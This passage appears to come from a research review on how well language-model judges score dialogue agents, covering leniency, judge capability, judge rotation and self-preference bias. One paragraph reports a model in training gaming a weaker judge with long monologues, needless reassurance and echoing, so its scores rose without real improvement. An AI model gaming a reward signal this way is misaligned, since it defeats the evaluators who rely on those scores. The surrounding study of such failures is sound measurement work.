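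The last proposed cause is that judges bunch their scores near the top of the scale. Adjeisah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions*, describe this as a known problem, along with a bias toward long and enthusiastic replies. They told their judge that a reply might be good, average or poor, described each band of a ten-point scale, and said that an ordinary acceptable reply should get about 5 or 6. These precautions were reasonable because their judge was Llama 2 13B, for which Thakur and colleagues had estimated a $P_+$ of 0.87.

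Bunched scores are especially misleading when a threshold turns them into successes or failures. Suppose two conversations deserve 3 and 6 out of 10, and the judge gives them 7 and 8. The order is right, but with a pass mark of 6 both count as successes, although the first should have failed.

How high or low a judge scores also depends on prompt details that shouldn't matter. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models score responses from 1 to 5, then reversed the order in which the prompt described the five scores. On one set of responses, this changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores and 46.2% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Showing GPT-4o a sample answer labelled with the top score changed 45.5% of its scores. These figures count changes in either direction, so they aren't evidence of leniency. They do suggest that a judge's severity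 depends on both the model and the prompt, and that a tester who changes both at once can't tell which change affected the scores.

### When the ranking survives

If $P_c$ and $P_+$ are the same for every agent, leniency doesn't change the expected ranking of agents, because the measured success rate always rises with the true rate. But it does make the ranking harder to detect. With 130 test conversations per agent, as in Deng and colleagues' emotional-support test, sampling noise alone would put an agent with a true rate of 40% ahead of one at 50% about 5% of the time. With Llama2-70B's error rates, that rises to about 13%.

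Some real judges come close to this benign case. Mistral 7B gave all nine quiz models higher scores than humans did, by 5 to 18 points, but its rankings still correlated with the human ones at 0.98 on average, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash gave scores about 0.12 higher on average than two DeepSeek judges did, but its scores correlated with theirs at 0.78 and 0.90. This compares judges only with each other, so it can't show that any of them was right.

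A judge can rank agents in the wrong order if it is more lenient towards one than another. Suppose agent A succeeds in 50% of conversations and the judge passes 10% of its failures, which gives a score of 55%. Agent B succeeds in only 40%, but its replies are long and warm, and the judge passes 40% of its failures. B scores 64% and ranks above A. B would overtake A if the judge passed anything more than 25% of B's failures.

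The quiz data contain such a reversal. Human annotators gave the chat version of Llama2-13B 56.5% and Mistral's instruction-tuned model 60.75%, while the Llama2-70B judge gave them 74.75% and 72.5%. Seven of the eleven language-model judges, including GPT-4 Turbo, ranked this pair in the opposite order from the human annotators. Only one of the Llama model's 400 answers matched a reference answer exactly, so something about their format may have misled the judges, or possibly the human annotator. An overall rank correlation of 0.98 therefore does not guarantee that a judge will rank two particular agents in the same order as humans do.

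The judge that miscounted teammates' errors shows how a criterion can favour one system. Its mistakes were correlated with the treatment being tested, so they biased the comparison instead of just adding noise. High agreement with people doesn't rule out such bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows that judges with what is usually called "almost perfect" agreement can still badly inflate the rate of false findings, in which a statistical test reports a difference between equally good systems. On several common measures, the risk returned to its normal level only when agreement exceeded 0.99.

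Dialogue tests give some reason to expect that judges are more lenient with some agents than with others. In LDPP's tests, changing the judge reversed the ranking of ProCoT and a version of LDPP. If each judge had treated all agents alike, the ranking would have stayed the same, unless sampling noise or changes in the conversations themselves altered it.

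## Are more capable judges more accurate?

The usual case for a strong judge starts with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared models' votes with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. One of its two sources was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from creative writing to maths. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

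The paper also compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the judge in most of the early dialogue tests. In 2023, GPT-4, the more capable model, was clearly better at ignoring answer order and padding. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and GPT-3.5 46% of the time. When they padded 23 answers by repeating a list in other words, GPT-3.5 judged the padded version better in 21 cases and GPT-4 in 2.

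GPT-4 was much less reliable at judging maths. Zheng and colleagues gave it ten maths questions with answers from two weak models, showing each pair in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers misled it. Asking it to reason before giving a verdict cut the failures to 6, and showing it a reference answer cut them to 3.

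We can't conclude much about today's judges from the 80% figure. If people disagree with each other on about a fifth of the pairs, a better judge has little room to score higher. The votes also record which answer people liked, and that may not be the correct one.

### Answers that are right or wrong

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a harder test based on correctness rather than taste. They took questions with known answers from exams, logic puzzles, and maths and programming contests, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. For each question that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. Since one model wrote both answers, differences in style give the judge little help. The judge sees each of the 350 pairs in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong.

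Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, scored 33.1%, GPT-4o 56.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%. The best score, 80.9%, came from o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing. This somewhat understates its accuracy, because a judge that guessed at random in each order would be right both times in only 25% of pairs.

By late 2026 the best judges had nearly solved this test. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested recent models as judges on JudgeBench and three other sets. LLMBar tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows the instructions, and on RewardBench 2 the judge picks the best of four answers. The last column shows agreement with the human votes on MT-Bench, excluding ties. All figures are percentages.

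| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 | MT-Bench votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.6 | 67.3 | 72.3 | 81.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4 | 87.8 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | 84.0 | 84.7 | 85.0 | not run |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.1 | 89.6 | 87.8 | not run |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | not run |

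(Subramanian combined the two orders by averaging, which is more forgiving than the original rule, so the 2024 and 2026 scores on JudgeBench are only roughly comparable.)

A judge's capability greatly affects its accuracy in the first three columns but has little effect in the fourth. Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, trails GPT-5.6 by 19 points on JudgeBench but by less than 2 on the MT-Bench human votes. A researcher who validated both judges only on MT-Bench would conclude that they were interchangeable.

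Reasoning before the verdict helps about as much as using a far larger model. It raised Qwen3.5-4B's JudgeBench score by 18 points, to the level of GPT-5.6 without reasoning. However, the median verdict with reasoning took 117 seconds on a laptop, so the 10,400 verdicts that Deng and colleagues' emotional-support test can require would take two weeks. Reproducing a result also requires knowing whether the judge reasoned, since GPT-5.6 makes less than half as many errors on JudgeBench with reasoning as without it.

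These tests measure how well a judge can tell a better answer from a worse one, not how lenient it is. A judge that scores both answers two points too high will still choose the same one. A judge that scores 94.7% on JudgeBench could therefore still pass too many conversations when it grades them one at a time, as self-play evaluation requires.

There is less evidence on single verdicts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compares judges on 200 graded proofs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 at deciding whether a proof should pass, at about a hundredth of the cost. The expensive models were better only at ordering the proofs by quality, with rank correlations with the human scores of 0.715 (Opus) and 0.704 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), against 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges. A success rate needs only the pass/fail decision,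 so paying for the strongest judge would have helped very little in this case.

### Marking answers the judge could not have written

Tan and colleagues tested whether checking an answer is easier than producing one by having four models both solve the JudgeBench questions and judge the pairs. Overall, the models' accuracy was similar on the two tasks. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%. But the results differed greatly between subjects. All four models were better at judging than solving in maths. In coding, where errors can be hard to spot without running the code, all four were better at solving, and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64% of the problems but judged only 26% of the pairs correctly.

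A judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own can exactly reverse the ranking of models that are more accurate than it is, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the 80 right plus 15 more. The judge marks these extra correct answers wrong, and it marks both models' remaining errors right because it makes the same ones. A therefore receives 95% instead of its true score of 85%, and B receives 85% instead of 95%.

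Giving a judge a reference answer can make it more accurate. Subramanian tested this with decision models, which return a probability for a fixed question (such as "is A or B better?") without writing any text. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference answer per question, and the decision model only had to judge whether each response agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 decision models then scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 with reasoning and from Opus 5.5. The weakest of the 14, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 66.6% to 88.0%.

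A capable model is still needed, but it doesn't have to be the judge. A strong model can write the reference answer once, and a cheaper model can apply it thousands of times. This works less well when a prompt has several acceptable answers. On RewardBench 2, adding a reference lowered the best decision model's score from 87.0% to 81.8%, presumably because many of the prompts have no single correct answer.

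Training a model to judge can also make up for lower general capability. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B judged 40.9% of the pairs correctly, while a version trained to score answers reached 62.3%, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Five models judge one another

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to strictness and to dialogue. Five models answered the MT-Bench questions, and then each model judged every answer, including its own. The study repeated this with MindEval, a test of mental-health support with 50 scenarios, each a ten-turn session with a simulated patient, scored on qualities such as empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. Every judge read the same transcripts, so any difference between judges comes from the judging alone. In most self-play tests, by contrast, a new judge also changes when the conversation stops.

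The weakest model in the group, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored all five models between 7.87 and 8.02 out of 10 on MT-Bench and put itself in a tie for first place. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same models from 5.99 to 8.68. The table shows each judge's average score and the gap between its highest and lowest scores, calculated from the paper's results.

| Judge | MT-Bench average (1–10) | MT-Bench gap | MindEval average (1–5) | MindEval gap |
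|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.96 | 0.15 | 3.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.79 | 0.67 | 4.27 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.55 | 2.58 | 3.38 | 1.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.99 | 2.72 | 3.45 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.79 | 2.69 | 3.23 | 3.10 |

The score gaps closely track the judges' capability. Qwen 2.5 7B is clearly much weaker than Gemini 3 Flash, so a judge that gives them the same score has missed a real difference. A wide gap doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, however.

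Gemini 3 Flash is the most lenient judge on MT-Bench, yet it separates the models as well as any other judge, giving the best an average score of 9.88 and the worst 7.16. On MindEval, it is among the harshest. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues conclude that a judge's strictness depends on the benchmark, not on how capable the judge is.

The paper's general conclusion clearly holds for MT-Bench. It fits the MindEval results less well, because the three most capable models there are also the three strictest judges. When capability is ranked by the average score each model received from the panel, its rank correlation with strictness is about −0.1 on MT-Bench and 0.9 on MindEval. Five judges are far too few to establish a pattern. But MindEval is the test that resembles emotional-support dialogue, so the argument that stronger judges are stricter has more support here than the paper's general conclusion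 suggests.

Even there, Gemini, the more capable judge, used a wider range of scores than Qwen, so "stricter" is a misleading description. Gemini scored the worst therapist (Qwen itself) 1.57 points lower than Qwen did and the best (Claude) 0.86 points higher. Its average was lower because it judged most of the five therapists to be not very good. With five excellent agents, switching from Qwen to Gemini might have raised the average. The leniency formula predicts roughly this pattern when a judge guesses less often.

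Strong judges also differ in how harshly they score. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from real requests to scientific agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other two judges gave it 8.22. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the scores were 4.80 and 6.36. GPT-5.6 Sol was much closer to the others on its own answers, with 7.90 against 8.11, which raises the separate problem of self-preference. A tester who replaces GPT-3.5 with a frontier model could therefore get quite different scores depending on which one they choose.

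A detailed marking scheme seems to help judges agree on rankings. *Magis-Bench* (2026) uses questions and official rubrics from Brazilian judicial examinations. Four strong models ranked 23 models, including some of the four themselves, almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 (1 is complete agreement). Some of that agreement probably comes from the spread of ability among the 23, since very unequal models are easier to rank consistently. In the CyclicJudge study, three different models came first on MT-Bench depending on the judge, while on MindEval, which has its own clinical criteria, four of the five judges produced the same order.

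### Why more test cases do not remove a judge's offset

If a judge is half a point too generous, testing on more conversations gives a more precise estimate of a number that is half a point too high. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues make this exact by splitting each score that an agent receives into parts:

$$X_{ij\ell} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_{ij} + \gamma_\ell + \varepsilon_{ij\ell}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average that the whole panel of judges would give the agent, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of question $i$ being easy or hard, $\beta_{ij}$ is the luck of the agent's $j$-th answer to it, $\gamma_\ell$ is the offset of judge $\ell$ from the panel, and $\varepsilon_{ij\ell}$ is everything else. With $n$ questions, $m$ answers to each, and $K$ judges drawn at random from a panel of $K_{\text{tot}}$, the variance of the final score is

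$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_\beta^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}$$

The first three terms shrink as the number of questions, $n$, grows. The last term comes from the judges' offsets and doesn't contain $n$. It shrinks only as the tester adds judges, and it reaches zero when the tester uses the whole panel.

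For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, with 80 questions, one answer each and one judge, the first three terms add up to 0.016 and the judge term is 0.339. Using 320 questions would cut the sum of the first three to 0.004 but leave the judge term unchanged, so the typical error would fall only from 0.60 points to 0.59. On both benchmarks and for all five models, the choice of judge was by far the largest source of variance.

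This offset matters most for absolute scores, such as a claim that an agent succeeds 84.6% of the time. It distorts a comparison between two agents only if it differs between them, as it does in the CyclicJudge data, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Qwen 1.14 points lower than the panel did and GPT-5.2 only 0.23 points lower.

The paper's remedy is to rotate the judges. The tester shuffles the test cases and assigns them to the judges in turn. With five judges, the first five cases go to judges 1 to 5, and the sixth goes to judge 1 again. Each judge marks a fifth of the cases, so the average offsets cancel, and the test needs only as many verdicts as it would with a single judge. In Deng and colleagues' emotional-support test, each of five judges would mark 26 of the 130 cases.

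To measure the benefit, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from their MT-Bench data, with five verdicts per question, and checked how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice. It differed in 51% of samples with a single judge, 33% with a randomly chosen judge for each answer, 27% with all five judges marking the same answer, and 20% with rotation. Rotation does better than having all five judges mark one answer because the five verdicts cover five different answers, which also averages out chance variation in the agent's performance. On MindEval, the top-ranked model differed in 20% of samples with a single judge and in none with any of the methods that use several judges.

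The 51% is not a serious problem, since the panel's top two models on MT-Bench were only 0.03 points apart and putting the second one first is a small mistake. A larger objection is that the panel's average can itself be wrong. If all five models overrate warm, fluent replies, that error is part of $\mu$ and rotation doesn't remove it. The panel also gives a fifth of the weight to Qwen 2.5 7B, whose MT-Bench scores carry almost no information about which model is better. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues acknowledge that someone would still have to calibrate the panel against human or expert scores.

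### Human ratings of conversations

Studies that do compare judges with people on conversations are less encouraging than JudgeBench. Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2025), in *MEDAL*, generated conversations between simulated users and chatbots in six languages, and had trained annotators rate 100 in each language from 1 to 5. They then asked six models to do the same, using the annotators' guidelines word for word. These are the correlations with the human ratings:

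| Judge | Reasons first? | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.45 |
| o3 | yes | 0.45 |

Reasoning seems to have helped the DeepSeek and Gemini judges, but o3 did no better than GPT-4.1, despite being much stronger on maths and science. These averages also don't show which faults the judges miss. Mendonça and colleagues asked whether each chatbot had shown particular problems. The judges were good at recognising conversations without a fault, but even the best had F1 scores below 40 out of 100 for detecting a lack of empathy, a lack of common sense or irrelevant replies. The weakest scored below 20 on empathy and common sense. In one English example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave full marks to a chatbot that never answered the user's question, while the human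 rating was 3.5.

Disagreement among the human annotators also limits these correlations, because a judge can't closely match ratings that differ from each other. The annotators' agreement on overall quality was modest, between 0.26 and 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and interviews with several of them indicated that the differences came from personal opinion. On the individual faults, though, the annotators matched one another considerably better than the models matched them, so human disagreement doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

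Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, found a similar limit with a stronger judge. They compared Claude Opus 4.5's scores for generated replies in everyday conversations with human scores. Even after a lot of work on the prompt, the two correlated at only 0.34 on intentionality and 0.35 on style, compared with above 0.5 on similarity of meaning and completeness of information. The pattern is plausible, but the comparison used 50 samples, so a correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.56.

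The same paper has some evidence in favour of capable judges. To reduce costs, Gandhi and colleagues used a model with 3 billion parameters as the judge during training. It agreed well with Opus on the two qualities they kept, with correlations above 0.5. But the model under training soon learned to exploit it with long monologues, needless reassurance and repetition of the other speaker's last words. Its scores from the judge kept rising, yet human annotators never preferred its replies to the real ones. These tricks were less effective against Opus. The researchers didn't train against Opus, so it's unknown what tricks would have worked on it. Still, for an agent like PPDPP, which learns from its judge's verdicts, a judge that is harder to exploit may matter more than a few points of correlation.

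### When the agent is as capable as the judge

A judge's accuracy depends on whose work it is judging. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had judges read code changes by 35 versions of a programming agent and decide whether each change fixed the reported problem. Their decisions were checked against the results of the software's own tests. As the agents became more capable, the judges accepted a larger share of their failed fixes. A follow-up with another agent in eight configurations gave the same result, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between an agent's capability and the rate of false acceptance. At the same time, the gap between the share of good fixes and the share of bad fixes that the judges accepted ($P_c$ in the leniency formula) shrank.

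A strong agent's failures presumably look more like successes, and JudgeBench is consistent with this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of the pairs that Tan and colleagues built from Claude's own right and wrong answers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell much less, from 56.6% on its own pairs to 53.9% on Claude's. Each model finds its own set particularly hard because the method selects questions that the model answers inconsistently.

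Probably the best argument for upgrading the judge is that one that was adequate for the agents of 2023 may well be too lenient for newer agents, even though the judge hasn't changed. Testers therefore have to keep upgrading the judge as agents improve. When they use the strongest available model to judge an agent built on that same model, the judge no longer has an advantage over the agent.

Dorner and colleagues work out what such a judge is still good for. Suppose a tester has human labels for a few conversations and a judge's verdicts for many. The tester can average the verdicts and then correct the result by the error found on the labelled ones:

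$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right)$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's verdict, $s$ the human label, $N$ the number of conversations with only a verdict and $n$ the number with both. If the judge passes 84% of the large set, and on the labelled set it passes 12 points more than people do, the corrected success rate is 72%. The correction removes the judge's leniency on average, whatever its size. The remaining question is how many human labels the judge saves. With the best possible weighting, $n$ labels plus unlimited verdicts are worth at most

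$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the labels no more often than the agent succeeds (and at least half the time). So the judge can at best double the value of the labels.

Adding a judge often less than doubles the value of a set of labels. If an agent succeeds in 80% of conversations and the judge correctly identifies about 80% of the successes and 80% of the failures, 100 labels plus the judge's verdicts are as informative as 136 labels alone. If the agent succeeds in only 40% of conversations and the judge is right 90% of the time, that figure rises to 271, so a capable judge can save a good deal of labelling on weak agents. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with exam questions, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models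 judged a much weaker one. With GPT-4 judging MT-Bench answers, it stayed below two throughout. Li found an even smaller gain when comparing two versions of an agent. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge narrowed the uncertainty by 5%, about as much as nine more labels would have.

A judge that agrees with the labels 90% of the time can still score one agent 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, so it could reverse the ranking of two agents that are almost 20 points apart. This problem can be avoided where judging is much easier than the task itself, because the judge can then be right more often than the agent succeeds.

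### Tutoring, bargaining and emotional support

Of the dialogue tasks, tutoring should benefit most from a more capable judge, because checking the Italian requires the kind of knowledge JudgeBench tests. But a tester could instead put the correct translation in the judge's prompt and use a cheaper model.

In bargaining, the judge determines whether there is a deal and at what price. GPT-3.5 already agreed closely with human labels on this, so a stronger model has little room to improve.

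Greater capability doesn't obviously make judges more accurate on tasks with rules and procedures, such as customer service. Li also tested four judges, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on conversations in which two agents handled customers' requests. The reference standard was whether the company's database ended up in the right state. By that measure one agent led by nine points, but one judge ranked the other agent higher because it penalised a procedural habit that the database check ignores. The habit may in fact have been a bad one, but the judge was applying a different standard of success from the benchmark's, and a more capable model with the same instructions could easily do the same.

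The evidence that more capable judges are more accurate is weakest for emotional support. On MindEval, strong judges separate good and bad therapists more sharply, and weak ones barely separate them on some tests, so replacing a very weak judge is sensible. Above that level, *MEDAL* gives little evidence that models better at maths and science are better at detecting a lack of empathy. In the CyclicJudge study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave GPT-5.2's therapy sessions 3.39 out of 5, while Llama 3.3 70B gave the same sessions 4.51. Those sessions have no human scores, so we can't tell which judge was more accurate.

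## Do judges favour their own outputs, and does capability help?

A judge shows self-preference if it tends to rate its own outputs above those of other models. The best model in a group should do this often, so a high rate is not by itself evidence of bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank all eight answers to each question, with the models' names hidden. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, and Qwen 3.8 27B did so in 18.8%. The eight models as a group also ranked Claude's answers first and Qwen's last, so these figures mostly reflect the quality of the answers.

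A judge's high rating of its own answers shows bias only if the answers don't deserve it. To check this, a tester needs either known correct answers or outside judges who rate the same text.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+), all with known answers. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties. They call self-preference legitimate when the judge's answer is right and the other model's is wrong, and harmful in the reverse case.

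Models that solved more of the questions preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three tests. Most of this self-preference was legitimate. On MATH500, when exactly one answer was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was correct 96.6% of the time.

On MATH500 and MMLU, more accurate models tended to choose their own answer more often when it was wrong and their competitor's was right. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of these cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU.

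A stronger judge can still give itself fewer undeserved wins overall, because its own answers are wrong less often. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, a weak judge's answer is wrong and its competitor's is right 40 times. If the judge chooses its own answer in half of those cases, it gets 20 undeserved wins. If a strong judge is in this position only 5 times and chooses its own answer in 86% of those cases, it gets about 4. This advantage shrinks as competitors improve, because a better competitor is right more often on the questions the judge gets wrong.

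Reasoning before the verdict lowered the harmful rate on MATH500 and MMLU for every model tested, and models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates.

### Would the judge have accepted anyone's wrong answer?

If a model can't solve a problem, it probably can't judge answers to that problem very well either. It might have chosen any plausible wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation. They start by defining bias as the average probability that a judge gives to its own answer, minus the share of pairs in which its answer really is better. This splits into two parts:

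$$\text{Bias} = \underbrace{(1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{ILSP}}_{\text{unearned credit}} - \underbrace{\text{Acc}\cdot(1-\text{LSP})}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}$$

Acc is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the average probability the judge gives to its own answer when that answer is worse, and LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the same average when that answer is better.

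For example, suppose a judge's answers are better in 60% of pairs, and it gives them a probability of 0.9 when they are better and 0.5 when they are worse. The unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the bias is 0.14. But a judge that tosses a coin for every verdict, and whose answers are better in only 30% of pairs, has a bias of 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20, although it has no preference.

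Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. Where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor's, and asked the judge again. They subtracted the probability the judge gave the replacement from the probability it gave its own answer, and counted only the difference as self-preference. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, of which 20.0 points remained after the subtraction. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained.

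The small average hides a less reassuring pattern. These are the MMLU results for the Qwen2.5 judges:

| Judge | Probability given to its own wrong answers (%) | Surplus over other models' wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9 | 2.8 |
| 7B | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| 14B | 60.0 | 12.9 |
| 32B | 67.6 | 17.1 |
| 72B | 62.0 | 19.3 |

The surplus grows at every step, so greater capability did not eliminate self-preference in this family. Self-preference can also vary between benchmarks for the same model. Llama 3.3 70B had a surplus of 23.3 points on MMLU and none on MATH500. Strong models make few mistakes, so their samples are small. The 20-point surplus on MATH500 comes from 20 questions.

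The replacement answers may be wrong in more obvious ways than the judge's own. When Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's, the results were consistent with the main ones but noisier, so the surplus is probably not just the judge agreeing with its own conclusion. The control could also remove too much, because if a replacement comes from a model related to the judge, the subtraction also removes any preference for related models.

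The benefit of reasoning looks less certain with the control in place. Asking judges to reason step by step had inconsistent effects, and self-preference rose on MMLU and in several Qwen models. Chen and colleagues found the lowest rates in models trained for long reasoning, rather than prompted to reason, so these results don't quite contradict theirs. Reasoning may also make a judge better at rejecting all wrong answers without removing the extra credit it gives its own.

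### Clear criteria help less than one might expect

Precise criteria should leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* using rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no requirements that the judge checks. Some requirements were entirely objective, such as whether a program passes a particular test. For each of 12 judges, the researchers divided the rate at which the judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

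On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it also had by far the highest ratio, about 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 95% accuracy, had a ratio of 1.8. GPT-5's high ratio means that its errors were heavily concentrated on its own work. Even a few such errors can produce a high ratio, because an accurate judge passes very few of other models' failures.

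GPT-5's programs might simply contain subtler bugs. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next, but zero in the easiest. Difficulty therefore explains some of the effect, but apparently not all of it.

On HealthBench, a test of medical chat, GPT-5 scored its own answers between 4 and 5 points out of 100 too high, relative to its usual strictness, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own almost 11 points too high. The reference was a majority vote of five other models, not doctors' judgements. Self-preference was stronger on requirements about communication than on accuracy, which is a concern for evaluating emotional support, where much of the verdict depends on communication.

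Ansari and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on conversations. They compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the seven other judges gave that answer, which controls for the answer's quality. On the doctors' questions, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7, while the others ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5's bias was only 0.97 places, but it could hardly have been larger, because the others already ranked its answers at about 2 and the highest possible rank is 1.

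The same models then played doctors in 200 consultations with a patient simulated by a Mistral model, which was unrelated to any of them. Judges ranked their own consultations between 0.53 and 0.62 places too high, depending on how many turns they saw. In each of the four families, the more capable model had the larger average bias, although the two Gemini models were almost equal.

A strict judge can also be biased towards itself. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers to the doctors' questions 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.2 places higher because it marked down the other models' answers even more. A tester who switched to Terra to remove leniency would get lower scores and a ranking that favours Terra. No doctors have rated the answers yet, so some judges may have been right about their own work and the other judges wrong.

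### Recognition, familiarity and labels

One proposed cause of self-preference is that judges recognise their own writing. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much more closely related to how well a judge could identify its own outputs than to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, give more weight to familiarity. Their judges were older open models from four families, and each judged text from other models, some in its own family and some not. Judges assigned about twice the probability to each word fragment in an answer from their own family as to one in an answer from another family. When the researchers adjusted for this difference, the statistical effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity is the cause, since models in the same family may have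 similar standards for a good answer as well as similar writing styles.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models then judged these choices without knowing who had made them. Two of the judges gave almost everything the same scores. Among the other eight, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges. This suggests that self-preference depends largely on how a text is written, at least in this unusual task.

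Labels also affected the scores. Selections scored about 4.9 out of 7 when the prompt described them as "your own selection" and about 4.5 when it attributed them to "another language model". The effect was the same whether or not the label was true. Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, found slightly less self-preference when they showed the models' real names. Perhaps a product name affects a judge differently from the words "your own". Hiding the names removes little of the bias, because most of it appears without them.

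### Relatives and students

Awuni and colleagues also show that a judge's preference for related models should be measured by comparing different judges on the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The preference was therefore about 7.6 points for both, compared with 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing a judge's support for related models' answers with its support for other answers mixes bias with quality. By that measure, Qwen looked biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

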